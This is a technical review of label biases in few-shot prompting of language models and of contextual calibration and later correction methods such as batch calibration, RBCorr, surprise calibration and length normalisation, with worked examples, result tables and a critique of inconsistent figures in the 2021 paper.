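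With four classes instead of two, the preference without demonstrations predicted the winning word in only 33% of collapsed cases, against 25% by chance, so it is one influence among several. The 2021 finding that models prefer some label words before they see any examples has held up well. "Common token bias" is a doubtful name for it, because how common a word is explains at best part of why models favour it.

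### Majority label bias in newer models

Majority label bias still occurs, but its strength varies widely. *Beyond Performance* (2024) tested Llama-2 and Mistral models with eight demonstrations and found that an uneven mix of labels had only a minor effect on most tasks unless the imbalance was extreme. Instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to it. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found smaller effects in larger and instruction-tuned models on four-shot SST-2.

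Medical images gave a different result. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that accept both images and text on whether skin lesions were malignant and whether chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. The share of positive answers rose almost linearly with the share of positive demonstrations. The shift formula would predict this if the models were less confident about X-rays than about film reviews, but nobody has compared the tasks on the same models.

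The extreme case is a prompt in which all demonstrations have the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models eight short descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then descriptions of dogs. No model labelled more than 12% of the dogs correctly. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 86% with balanced labels, 42% with seven "cat" demonstrations and one "dog", and 0% with eight "cat" demonstrations. This last result may not be an error, because a task where the answer is always "cat" would also have eight demonstrations labelled "cat".

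The bias can be stronger in one direction than the other. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. On one dataset, human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted 86.0% when the prompt contained three "Yes" demonstrations and one "No". With one "Yes" and three "No", it accepted 58.0%, no fewer than with a balanced prompt.

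Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model is already biased towards "Yes", so extra "Yes" examples strengthen the bias while extra "No" examples only cancel it. If so, the model should also accept too many answers after balanced demonstrations, but it accepted about 55%. They tested only one set of demonstrations for each unbalanced ratio, and the mostly "Yes" set also had a different mix of question types. The asymmetry may therefore come from those particular examples.

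### When the last label loses

The claim about recency bias needs the largest correction. In Guo and Yuan's alternating prompts with eight demonstrations, the last label was always the second word of the pair. Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 collapsed 20 times between them on these prompts, 18 of them towards the first word. Recency bias can't explain those 18 collapses, and neither can majority label bias, since both labels were equally common. Recency bias may still have been present but outweighed by a strong preference for the first word.

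Prompts with an odd number of demonstrations test the two biases more directly. Adding one demonstration to an alternating prompt that ends on "false" makes "true" both the last label and the most common one, so both biases should produce more "true" answers. With ten or more demonstrations, Llama-3 instead answered "true" less often when the number was odd (28% to 44% of the time) than when it was even (79% to 91%).

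Guo and Yuan saw similar reversals in several models and have no explanation for them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports attention heads that lower the probability of the most recently seen label, which could explain the reversals.

Other patterns still produce recency bias. When Guo and Yuan put all the "ancient" demonstrations before all the "modern" ones, all five models collapsed onto "modern", much as GPT-3 behaved after P P N N. Three of the five had collapsed onto "ancient" when the labels alternated. In one of Liu's tests, a single correctly labelled "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last among eight demonstrations, but had no effect when it came first. However, even ending the prompt with several examples of the same label doesn't always make a model favour that label. Llama-3 chose "cat" 89% of the time after a prompt that ended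 with four "dog" demonstrations.

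## How does contextual calibration work, and what did it achieve in 2021?

Contextual calibration uses an input with no content to measure how strongly a prompt biases the model towards each label, then corrects every prediction for that bias. It needs no labelled data beyond the demonstrations already in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested it on eleven tasks. Accuracy rose in most of their comparisons, in a few by more than 30 percentage points.

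### The steps

For a classification task, the method works as follows:

1. Keep the format and the demonstrations exactly as they are, but replace the test input with "N/A". Record the renormalised probability of each label.
2. Do the same with an empty string, and with the word MASK in square brackets, which some other language models use as a blank.
3. Average the three results to get one content-free probability per label.
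4. For each real input, divide the probability of each label by that label's content-free probability.
5. Predict the label with the highest result.

The first three steps take three extra runs of the model, no matter how many inputs the user then classifies. Changing the demonstrations, their order or the format will change the content-free probabilities, so the user has to repeat these steps for every new prompt, which is why the method is called contextual.

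Zhao and colleagues write it as a special case of a standard correction:

q = softmax(Wp + b)

Here p is the list of label probabilities, W is a matrix that rescales them, b is a list of numbers added to them, and softmax turns the result into values that add up to one. Researchers normally fit W and b to labelled data. Contextual calibration instead sets

W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

where p_cf is the list of content-free probabilities. Multiplying by this W divides each label's probability by its own content-free probability and never mixes one label with another.

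A matrix that could mix labels would quickly become too large as the vocabulary grows. With about 50,000 tokens, it would have 2.5 billion entries, compared with 50,000 for the simple version. In a Princeton lecture, *Calibration of prompting LLMs*, Yen and Murahari (2022) add that a simple correction is enough if the biases only shift the output, and that a more flexible one would be hard to fit with a handful of examples.

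### With two labels, only the threshold moves

In the film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of Positive and 38.2% of Negative. Suppose, using "N/A" alone for simplicity, that it gives a real review 60% Positive. Without calibration the prediction is Positive. With calibration, the scores are

Positive: 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97

Negative: 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05

and the prediction becomes Negative. The review made Positive slightly less likely than no review at all did.

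For a review with Positive probability p, the calibrated prediction is Positive when p / 0.618 is greater than (1 − p) / 0.382, which simplifies to p > 0.618. So with two labels, the calculation only moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.618.

In log-odds, the method subtracts the value for "N/A" from the value for the review (0.405 − 0.481 = −0.076). This fits a model in which log-odds are the sum of the evidence in the input, e(x), and a constant push, b. If "N/A" contains no evidence, its log-odds equal b. The method therefore assumes that "N/A" is neutral and that the push is the same for real reviews.

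The calibrated values aren't good measures of confidence. This kind of correction usually works on logits, the raw scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities, but OpenAI's interface supplied only the probabilities. Applying softmax to rescaled probabilities moves them closer together. With the prompt above, even a review that GPT-3 scored as 100% Positive would have a calibrated value of 83%. This doesn't affect the predicted label, because softmax never changes which value is largest.

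### Division and subtraction

For tasks without a fixed list of answers, Zhao and colleagues set W to the identity matrix and b to −p_cf, so the method subtracts the content-free probabilities instead of dividing by them.

With two labels, the two versions always agree. Positive wins under subtraction when p − 0.618 is greater than (1 − p) − 0.382, which again means p > 0.618. With three labels they can differ, as in this invented case:

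| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-free probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability for the test input | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| After division | 1.10 | 0.70 | **1.30** |
| After subtraction | **0.06** | −0.09 | 0.03 |

Division selects class 3, which has the largest relative increase, from 0.10 to 0.13, while subtraction selects class 1, which has the largest absolute increase. Only division matches the shift formula, because it changes the log-odds between any two labels by the same amount for every input.

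Zhao and colleagues found that division worked better for classification and subtraction for open-ended tasks. They don't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that ratios become erratic when the candidates include the whole vocabulary. If the right token's probability rises from 2% to 90%, the ratio is 45, but an irrelevant token that rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a ratio of 100. Division would therefore pick the irrelevant token, while subtraction would pick the right one by a wide margin.

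On these tasks they calibrated only the first token of the answer and let the model continue normally. They found that the rest was highly predictable once the first token was fixed. For example, an airline name that starts with "american" will almost certainly continue with "airlines". Yen and Murahari consider the method unsuitable for generating multi-token answers, and it would be a poor fit for an essay, where the first word does little to determine the rest.

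### Results on GPT-3

The main experiment covered six classification tasks, the LAMA fact-completion task, and four tasks in which the model extracts a detail from a sentence, such as the name of a film's director. For each task, Zhao and colleagues fixed the format, drew five random sets of demonstrations and put each set in an arbitrary order. They ran the model with 0, 1, 4 and 8 demonstrations, using the same sets with and without calibration.

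The table shows the mean and standard deviation of classification accuracy across the five sets, with four demonstrations. AGNews sorts news articles into four topics, and TREC sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person or a number.

| Task | 2.7B, before | 2.7B, after | 175B, before | 175B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 43.3 ± 8.3 | 71.1 ± 8.5 | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
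| TREC | 25.8 ± 11.5 | 38.6 ± 13.2 | 60.2 ± 7.6 | 69.7 ± 1.4 |
| CB | 43.5 ± 11.9 | 54.2 ± 4.7 | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |
| RTE | 44.0 ± 1.4 | 54.5 ± 4.7 | 58.7 ± 11.9 | 60.4 ± 8.1 |
| SST-2 | 59.1 ± 10.2 | 79.9 ± 7.8 | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| DBPedia | 61.0 ± 12.8 | 66.0 ± 7.5 | 84.6 ± 5.8 | 86.9 ± 4.0 |

Contextual calibration worked best on AGNews. With the largest GPT-3 and no demonstrations, it raised accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. With four demonstrations, it raised accuracy by 25 points and cut the standard deviation from 10.9 to 1.3, so almost any set of demonstrations worked about equally well.

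Calibration raised mean accuracy in 43 of the 48 classification comparisons across both model sizes and all four numbers of demonstrations. It left accuracy unchanged in one and lowered it in four. The average gain was 11.3 points overall, with 12.9 for the small model and 9.6 for the large one.

Part of this gain may come from the fact that Zhao and colleagues did not balance the labels of the demonstrations. Four demonstrations drawn at random from two equally common classes have uneven labels five times in eight, and a user could avoid the resulting majority label bias by choosing two from each class. But this can't be the main explanation, because the average gain was just as large, at nearly 13 points, in prompts with no demonstrations.

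Gains on the other five tasks were much smaller, averaging 3.4 points over 40 comparisons. The restriction to the first token does not seem to explain this, since LAMA, where every answer is a single token, gained only 2.3 points on average. The largest improvement was in extracting departure days from travel requests, where the small model with one demonstration scored 42.3% before calibration and 65.6% after.

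*Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) reports that contextual calibration also raised the average four-shot accuracy of BLOOM, an open model not made by OpenAI, from 71.7% to 75.9%, though a rival method did better.

### Where calibration did nothing or did harm

Calibration helped little when the model was already accurate. With eight demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 scored 95.6% on SST-2 before calibration and 95.3% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

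On RTE, which asks whether a passage supports a statement, calibration did almost nothing for the largest model, even though it had plenty of room to improve. Accuracy stayed at 57.8% with no demonstrations and went from 66.2% to 65.5% with eight. The small model rose from slightly below 50% to between 49.5% and 54.8%, which is still hardly better than guessing. With two labels, calibration can only move the threshold between them, so it can't help a model whose probabilities barely distinguish supported statements from unsupported ones. That is probably what happened here, although a badly estimated threshold could have the same effect.

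The worst result was GPT-2's on CB with no demonstrations, where calibration reduced accuracy from 44.6% to 17.9%, or from 25 correct answers to 10 out of 56. Picking among the three labels at random would get about a third right. The correction probably pushed many answers onto a label that was rarely correct. Without demonstrations, GPT-2 also lost 6 points on DBPedia and 2.5 on RTE.

These failures were exceptions even for GPT-2, whose accuracy improved in 38 of 44 comparisons. All five losses occurred with zero or one demonstration. But a user without labelled data could not have known that CB was one of the exceptions, because the method estimates the bias without checking whether correcting for it improves the answers.

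### Did accuracy become more stable?

Zhao and colleagues say that calibration considerably reduced the variation between sets of demonstrations in most cases and didn't increase it by much in the others. Their results support this for the large model but not for the small one. On the classification tasks, the standard deviation fell in 16 of 18 comparisons for the 175-billion-parameter model, but in only 8 of 18 for the 2.7-billion-parameter model. On TREC, the small model's standard deviation rose at every number of demonstrations. A standard deviation based on five sets is imprecise, so many of the individual changes mean little, but the contrast between 16 and 8 is stronger evidence.

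An increase in standard deviation did not always mean that calibration had made results worse. On RTE with four demonstrations, the standard deviation of the small model's accuracy rose from 1.4 to 4.7 because its accuracy was no longer stuck near 44%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested stability across formats, using all fifteen SST-2 formats with the small GPT-3 and a fixed set of demonstrations. Calibration raised the average and worst accuracy and reduced the spread. They repeated the test with fifteen phrasings of three LAMA questions: where a person was born, where a person died, and where an organisation has its headquarters. Calibration again raised the average and worst accuracy, but they don't claim that it reduced the spread.

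Zhao and colleagues did not report how calibration affected the variation across the 24 orders of a set, and their main experiment used only one order per set. It's reasonable to expect calibration to help, because changing the order also changes the content-free probabilities.

### How good an estimate does "N/A" give?

To see how much more accurate contextual calibration could be, Zhao and colleagues compared it with an oracle that uses labelled validation data to find the best scaling factor for each label. On AGNews with the largest GPT-3, contextual calibration came surprisingly close to the oracle's accuracy without using that data.

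This is the best evidence in the paper that a meaningless input can reveal the bias accurately. It also implies that most of the remaining errors on AGNews could not be fixed by any method that only rescales the labels. However, the paper makes this comparison only on AGNews, where calibration worked exceptionally well. An oracle for RTE or CB would have been more informative, since it could have shown whether calibration failed there because the bias was badly estimated or because the model lacked the information.

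They also tried different content-free inputs, on AGNews with no demonstrations and on SST-2 with one:

| Content-free input | AGNews | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 48.5 | 66.5 |
| "N/A" | 64.5 | 74.2 |
| MASK in brackets | 63.8 | 74.5 |
| Empty string | 64.7 | 72.9 |
| Average of these three | 66.5 | 79.0 |
| "the" | 59.0 | 69.1 |
| "abc" | 57.3 | 77.5 |
| "the man." | 62.0 | 79.4 |
| Random letters | 64.5 | 79.3 |
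| Random letters and digits | 65.5 | 78.4 |

Calibrating with any of the inputs tested beat not calibrating, but the size of the gain depended on the input. On SST-2, "the" gained less than 3 points and "the man." gained almost 13, though there is no obvious reason why one would be so much more neutral than the other. An input that works well on one task can also be mediocre on another. For example, "abc" did better than "N/A" on SST-2 but worse than every other input on AGNews.

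Averaging the three standard inputs worked better than using any one of them, possibly because their slight individual biases partly cancel out. Zhao and colleagues chose this combination because it did best on AGNews, then used it everywhere else. The AGNews results are therefore slightly inflated, but the advantage over "N/A" alone was only 2 points, compared with gains of 15 to 30.

### Figures that don't fit together

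Several numbers in the paper are inconsistent, though none of them changes the overall picture. The abstract puts the improvement at "up to 30.0% absolute", and Zhao and colleagues repeat this in the conference abstract. It matches the zero-shot gain on AGNews exactly. But the detailed results include larger gains:

| Model, task and demonstrations | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, DBPedia, none | 22.0 | 59.7 | 37.7 |
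| GPT-2, DBPedia, one | 33.6 | 69.5 | 35.9 |
| GPT-3 2.7B, DBPedia, one | 25.9 | 61.6 | 35.7 |
| GPT-2, film directors, one | 26.2 | 58.8 | 32.6 |

The largest gain is therefore higher than the figure in the abstract. The average gain of 11.3 points on classification is a better guide than the maximum to what a user could expect.

A more serious problem is that all sixteen LAMA figures for GPT-2, including the standard deviations, are identical to those for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. One row is almost certainly a copy of the other. A caption elsewhere in the paper refers to "GPT-2 2.7B", a size that belongs to GPT-3, which suggests that the two models' results got mixed up. The duplicate is in the revised version that Zhao and colleagues posted in June 2021, a month before the conference. Until someone reruns the experiment, the LAMA figures are evidence about only one of these models.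 The figures for extracting film genres with eight demonstrations also match across two sizes of GPT-3.

Another of the paper's claims doesn't match its results. Zhao and colleagues write that adding a first demonstration lowered accuracy on four tasks (TREC, AGNews, DBPedia and SST-2) and that calibration removed the drop in three of them. In their main results, the small GPT-3 improved on SST-2, from 57.2% to 67.3%. Its accuracy fell on the other three tasks, as well as on CB and on extracting film directors. Calibration removed the drops on DBPedia and film directors, shrank those on TREC and AGNews, and increased the one on CB from 10.8 points to 17.0.

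Zhao and colleagues report that the small GPT-3, when calibrated, sometimes beat the uncalibrated large one by up to 19.3 points, although the large model has more than 50 times as many parameters. The 19.3-point gap comes from AGNews without demonstrations, where the small model reached 63.2% and the large one 43.9%. When both were calibrated, the large model led with 73.9%.

### Is prompt engineering still necessary?

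Prompt engineering means trying out formats and demonstrations to find a prompt that works well. Zhao and colleagues claim that calibration makes the best, average and worst prompts all more accurate and brings their accuracies closer together, so users can get good results with less effort. They say prompt engineering is still needed, and that fine-tuning can still be more accurate in some cases. They leave to future work whether calibration makes fine-tuning less necessary.

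In the paper's own results, the choice of prompt still mattered after calibration. With four SST-2 demonstrations, the small GPT-3 averaged 79.9% after calibration, and the standard deviation was 7.8 points. The best order found without calibration scored 93.4%. But finding such an order requires labelled data or a search, while calibration requires three extra runs of the model.

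## When does contextual calibration fail, and what do later methods do?

Contextual calibration fails when an input such as "N/A" gives a poor estimate of the bias, or when the errors have another cause. Most later methods also correct the label probabilities but estimate the bias differently.

### One rule, several reference points

Guo and Yuan point out that these methods all apply the same rule. With two labels, the program predicts Positive when

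log-odds(x) > c

where c is a reference point. Without calibration, c is zero. With more labels, each label has its own reference point, and the label that exceeds its own by the most wins.

The methods differ in how they set c. Holtzman and colleagues proposed PMI scoring in 2021, named after pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely one thing makes another. Fei and colleagues proposed domain-context calibration in 2023, and Zhou and colleagues proposed batch calibration in 2024. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) added a version that uses a small labelled sample.

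| Method | Reference point | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Log-odds for "N/A" and two similar inputs, after the same demonstrations | Three extra runs per prompt |
| PMI scoring | Log-odds after a short phrase that introduces the task but contains no question | One extra run |
| Domain-context calibration | Log-odds for random words from the task's own texts, averaged over several draws | Unlabelled texts and extra runs |
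| Batch calibration | Average log-odds of the test inputs | A batch of test inputs |
| RBCorr | Average log-odds of a separate sample with equally many inputs per class | About 100 labelled inputs |

The ideal reference point is usually close to the bias the prompt adds regardless of the input. Contextual calibration estimates this bias using "N/A", which it assumes is neutral. An average over real inputs matches the bias only if the evidence for the two labels cancels out across those inputs.

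### When "N/A" gives the wrong answer

Bhatt and Ivanova compared three of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using prompts with an instruction and two demonstrations. The table shows accuracy before correction and the change after it, in percentage points. The first two tasks, checking sums and answering questions about very short stories (bAbI), have yes-or-no answers. In SNLI and MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. MMLU consists of exam questions with four options, A to D.

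| Dataset | Before | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| bAbI | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| SNLI | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MultiNLI | 49.2 | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 |
| MMLU, humanities | 52.5 | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| MMLU, social science | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| MMLU, STEM | 52.1 | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, other | 68.3 | −9.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

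On two more yes-or-no datasets, all three methods gained 6.0 to 8.5 points. Across all ten datasets, contextual calibration gained an average of 1.4 points, batch calibration 6.5 and RBCorr 7.0.

Bhatt and Ivanova also used total variation distance to measure how far the model's answers were from an even split. The distance is half the sum of the differences between each label's share of the answers and its true share. For two equally common labels, it is the difference between either label's share of the answers and 50%. On bAbI it was 0.41, so the model gave one answer 91% of the time and the other 9%.

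When the classes are equally common, this distance also limits accuracy to 1 minus the distance, or 59% for bAbI. The model scored 59.0%, so almost all of its rare answers must have been right. It could tell the questions apart very well, which is why moving the threshold helped so much.

On the MMLU questions, the model had little bias at first, and contextual calibration created a strong one. In social science, it raised the distance from 0.038 to 0.386. On the STEM questions, the distance reached 0.516 after calibration, about the same as if the model gave the same letter 77% of the time.

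The likely reason is that "N/A" comes with no answer options. A real MMLU question has four, and the letters A to D mean nothing without them. The model's preference among the bare letters may be very different from its preference when the letters stand for real answers. Bhatt and Ivanova don't test this explanation, but it fits the fact that the two methods based on real questions did almost no harm.

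The instruction-tuned version of the same model was much less sensitive to the choice of method. Contextual calibration lowered its MMLU score by between 0.3 and 1.7 points and raised its scores elsewhere by up to 4.4 points.

The SNLI results show that removing more bias doesn't always produce more correct answers. Before correction, the model never answered "contradiction", although the last demonstration in the prompt had that label. RBCorr reduced the distance from an even split from 0.333 to 0.111. Contextual calibration reduced it only to 0.304 but gained more than twice as much accuracy.

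### When labels shouldn't score equally

For some tasks, the model is right to prefer one label when the input has no content. A blank message isn't hate speech, and a blank review on a five-point scale is neutral. If a model gives these answers to "N/A", contextual calibration treats this correct preference as bias and lowers that label's probability for every real input.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested contextual calibration on five datasets with labels of this kind. Two used five-point review scales, one used three levels of sentiment, and two had labels for whether a post was hateful or offensive. On Qwen3-8B, contextual calibration lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points.

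They also reversed the numbering of the labels, so that 1 stood for "very positive" instead of "very negative", and counted how often this changed the predicted class. With contextual calibration, the share of changed predictions rose by 3.3 points. It should have fallen, because contextual calibration measures the bias separately for each version of the prompt.

Both changes are small for test sets of 200 items each, even with three sets of demonstrations, so they are better evidence that the method didn't help than that it did harm. Wang and colleagues don't say why it failed, and labels that shouldn't score equally are only one possible reason. A prompt that asked the model to compare items reduced the share of changed predictions by 18.1 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so redesigning the task worked better than correcting the model's output.

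### Using real inputs instead

Batch calibration doesn't require a neutral input. It averages the model's log-odds over the inputs the user wants to classify, which needs no labels or extra runs. But this average depends on how common each class is.

Suppose a prompt adds 1.5 to the log-odds of every review, and the reviews come in four strengths. The table shows two invented batches of 100 reviews, one balanced and one 90% favourable.

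| Review | Log-odds | Balanced batch | 90% favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly favourable | 4.5 | 25 | 45 |
| Mildly favourable | 2.5 | 25 | 45 |
| Mildly unfavourable | 0.5 | 25 | 5 |
| Clearly unfavourable | −1.5 | 25 | 5 |
| Average log-odds | | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Accuracy, no calibration | | 75% | 95% |
| Accuracy, batch calibration | | 100% | 55% |

In the balanced batch, the average equals the push of 1.5, and the new threshold classifies every review correctly. In the other batch, the many favourable reviews raise the average to 3.1. Batch calibration treats this increase as bias in the model, so all 45 mildly favourable reviews fall below the new threshold and the program labels them Negative.

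According to Guo and Yuan, Zhou and colleagues name their method's dependence on a batch as its main limitation. Bhatt and Ivanova describe a version that updates the average as new batches arrive. This would reduce random error in the first few batches, but it wouldn't help in the example above, because the average would stay near 3.1 with more reviews from the same source.

RBCorr solves this problem by choosing the same number of inputs from each class. In the example, such a sample would again average 1.5, whatever the mix of reviews in the batch. Bhatt and Ivanova tried samples of 20 to 1,000 questions and found that 100 generally gave stable results and that larger samples brought only marginal gains.

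RBCorr needs someone to label those inputs, though it uses the labels only to balance the sample. A user with labels could also search for the threshold that gives the most correct answers, as Zhao and colleagues did to see how accurate the model could be with the best threshold. The average log-odds of a balanced sample is halfway between the two classes' averages, which isn't always the best place for the threshold.

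### A correction rarely works elsewhere

Needing a labelled sample would be less of a burden if one correction could work for many prompts. Bhatt and Ivanova tested this on ten datasets, with three prompt formats and twelve models from three families. They calculated a correction in one setting and applied it in another that differed in only one respect. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction that a correction calculated for the new setting would have achieved.

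| What changed | Pairs tested | Successful | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 22% | +1.3 points |
| Model | 1,008 | 10% | −0.1 points |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10% | 0.0 points |

The test conditions were quite favourable to transfer, since corrections moved only between models of the same family and between datasets with the same type of question. The 80% standard is strict, but even on average, an old correction was no better than none on a new model or prompt format.

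This supports Zhao and colleagues' decision to measure the bias separately for each prompt, since the bias seems to depend on the particular combination of model, task and prompt.

### How well do the methods repair a collapsed model?

Guo and Yuan tested the methods on label collapse, an extreme bias in which a model gives nearly every input the same label. Using eight demonstrations, they counted how often each method restored a reasonable balance of answers in 45 collapsed combinations of model and label pair.

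Contextual calibration and domain-context calibration each repaired 16 of the 45 conditions, 15 of them the same. Random words from the task's texts thus worked no better than "N/A" in this test. PMI scoring repaired only four. Batch calibration, which subtracts the average log-odds, rebalanced all 45 and restored accuracy in 36 of them.

The PMI result is weak evidence about the 2021 method because Guo and Yuan tested a variant. They subtracted the model's log-odds for the same review without demonstrations. This value leaves out the bias that the demonstrations add. It also contains some of the model's evidence about the review, so subtracting it can remove useful information along with the bias.

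Batch calibration's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the test sets were balanced and subtracting an average normally leaves a good share of the inputs on each side of zero, even if the log-odds are pure noise. The 36 conditions with restored accuracy are more meaningful. In a follow-up with three new label pairs, batch calibration rebalanced all 298 collapsed conditions but restored accuracy in only 207.

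### Why "N/A" underestimates strong biases

Guo and Yuan's data also suggest why contextual calibration failed so often. In the collapsed conditions, the bias estimated from "N/A" nearly always had the right direction but was often too small. If real reviews have average log-odds of +6 and "N/A" has +3, subtracting 3 leaves the average review at +3, and the model still gives almost every review the same label.

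For the 38 most severe collapses, Guo and Yuan divided the log-odds for content-free inputs by the average log-odds for real inputs. Contextual calibration failed in all 18 attempts where this ratio was below 0.55, but worked four times out of five where it was 0.8 or higher.

Adding demonstrations can make the estimate worse. In one of the diffusion models, contextual calibration kept predictions balanced between "positive" and "negative" with up to 16 demonstrations, but with 24 the model again labelled everything "positive". Guo and Yuan explain that the bias from the demonstrations had become larger than the correction.

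The gap between the two methods was even wider with four labels. Guo and Yuan asked seven models to sort news articles into four topics, with various sets of label words. Batch calibration repaired 824 of the 894 collapsed conditions, while contextual calibration repaired 49. With four labels there are more biases to estimate, and one bad estimate can make a model predict one label too often.

### A case where neither method helped

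Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, found no such advantage for batch calibration. They gave two models short extracts from computer logs, half of which showed a fault, and asked whether each one did. They called a combination of model, dataset and prompt degenerate if the model reported a fault in more than 85% or less than 15% of the extracts.

| Prompt | No correction | Contextual | Batch |
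|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed demonstrations | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three similar past cases | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Total | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Surprisingly, batch calibration left so many lopsided results on balanced data, perhaps because a few extreme values dominated the average. If 90 extracts have log-odds of +1 and ten have −10, the average is −0.1, so the 90 are all above it and still get the same label. Patel and colleagues don't report the distribution of log-odds, so it isn't clear whether this happened.

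Including three similar past cases with their correct labels in the prompt worked much better. None of the eight combinations was then degenerate, even without correction. Patel and colleagues argue that such cases give the model information about the extract in question, which a fixed correction can't do. Some of the benefit may have come from near-duplicates, because the search for similar cases excluded only the extract itself.

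### When every input has its own demonstrations

When demonstrations are chosen to suit each input, the bias changes with them, so contextual calibration needs three extra runs per input instead of three per prompt. A single average over a batch does not account for the differences between prompts.

Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, estimate the bias from the demonstrations themselves. A model that reads a prompt from left to right computes a probability for each demonstration's label just before it reaches that label. Tan and colleagues define surprise as

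surprise = −ln p(correct label)

where p depends on the demonstration's input and on all earlier demonstrations. If the model expected the label with 90% probability, the surprise is 0.11. If it expected it with 10%, the surprise is 2.30. These probabilities come from the same run that classifies the test input.

Their idea is that a surprising label changes the model's predictions more than an expected one. To test this, they added different demonstrations to a fixed prompt and measured the model's bias after each. Among added demonstrations with the same label, more surprising ones pushed the bias further towards that label. Overall, though, the bias tended to move away from the most recent label, which they call anti-recency bias. This is another case where a newer model behaves in the opposite way to GPT-3.

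The method turns these observations into a correction as follows:

1. For each demonstration, record how strongly the model expected each label, with a minus or plus sign to mark which label was correct.
2. Feed this sequence to a small neural network, which produces one correction per label.
3. Train the network on labelled inputs so that the corrected probabilities favour the right labels.
4. Apply the network to new prompts without any extra runs of the language model.

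The table gives average accuracy on eight datasets. Tan and colleagues used three demonstrations, which they chose for their word overlap with the input, and calculated the contextual correction separately for each input.

| Model | No correction | Contextual | Batch | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74.1 | 72.8 | 76.5 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.4 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 81.0 |

Contextual calibration lowered accuracy in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 7.7 points. It also produced large gains, such as 12.8 points for the larger model on MultiNLI. Surprise calibration never lowered accuracy in these tests.

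It's less clear that the method works because of surprise. When Tan and colleagues removed the size of the surprise and kept only its sign, the network's input contained only the labels and their order. Accuracy changed by less than one point on each of four datasets, including SST-2 and MultiNLI, and it rose on MultiNLI. Much of the benefit may come from learning how a model responds to different sequences of labels.

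Surprise calibration also needs labelled training data, which few-shot prompting was meant to avoid. Another method that learns its correction from labelled data reached 76.8% and 79.6%, about one to two points below surprise calibration. Tan and colleagues didn't compare surprise calibration with fine-tuning, the obvious alternative for someone with enough labels.

### Labels made of several tokens

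Many real labels are longer than one token. Zhao and colleagues compared only the first token of each label, which can't distinguish "very positive" from "very negative". Replacing these labels with "great" and "terrible" solves the problem for film reviews, but a bank that sorts customer messages may need labels such as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate", which both start with "card".

When a whole label is scored by the product of its tokens' probabilities, long labels are rarely chosen, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) call this label length bias in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*.

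Length normalisation takes the nth root of the probability of a label with n tokens, to remove the penalty on longer labels. But this introduces a bias towards labels with predictable endings. After "Business &", the word "Finance" is almost certain, which raises the label's average token probability even if the text has nothing to do with business.

Dividing the unnormalised probability by its value for "N/A" can be even worse, because small differences multiply across tokens. If a real input makes each of a label's 60 tokens only 20% more likely than "N/A" does, the label's score is 1.2⁶⁰, or about 56,000.

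Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense illustrate these errors with a deliberately absurd example. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate the sentence "This product has completely changed my life for the better!" and included the long opening sentence of *A Tale of Two Cities* as a possible label. The table shows the scores for three of the six labels.

| Label | Raw probability | Length-normalised | Calibrated | Both |
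|---|---|---|---|---|
| very positive | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.00 | **0.81** |
| positive | **0.86** | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| It was the best of times ... | 0.00 | **0.41** | **0.99** | 0.04 |

Only the combination, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call normalised contextual calibration, chose the correct label, "very positive". It takes the nth root, then divides the result by the same quantity for content-free inputs.

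They tested it on eight datasets with five demonstrations and scored the results by macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 54.2 without correction, 54.7 with length normalisation, 15.4 with calibration alone and 63.5 with both. Zhao and colleagues never applied their method to whole labels, so the 15.4 isn't a result for the 2021 method.

Length normalisation made much more difference than the method of estimating the bias. It raised the averages of four calibration methods, including batch and domain-context calibration, from between 15.4 and 22.2 to between 62.1 and 65.9. Batch calibration did best with length normalisation.

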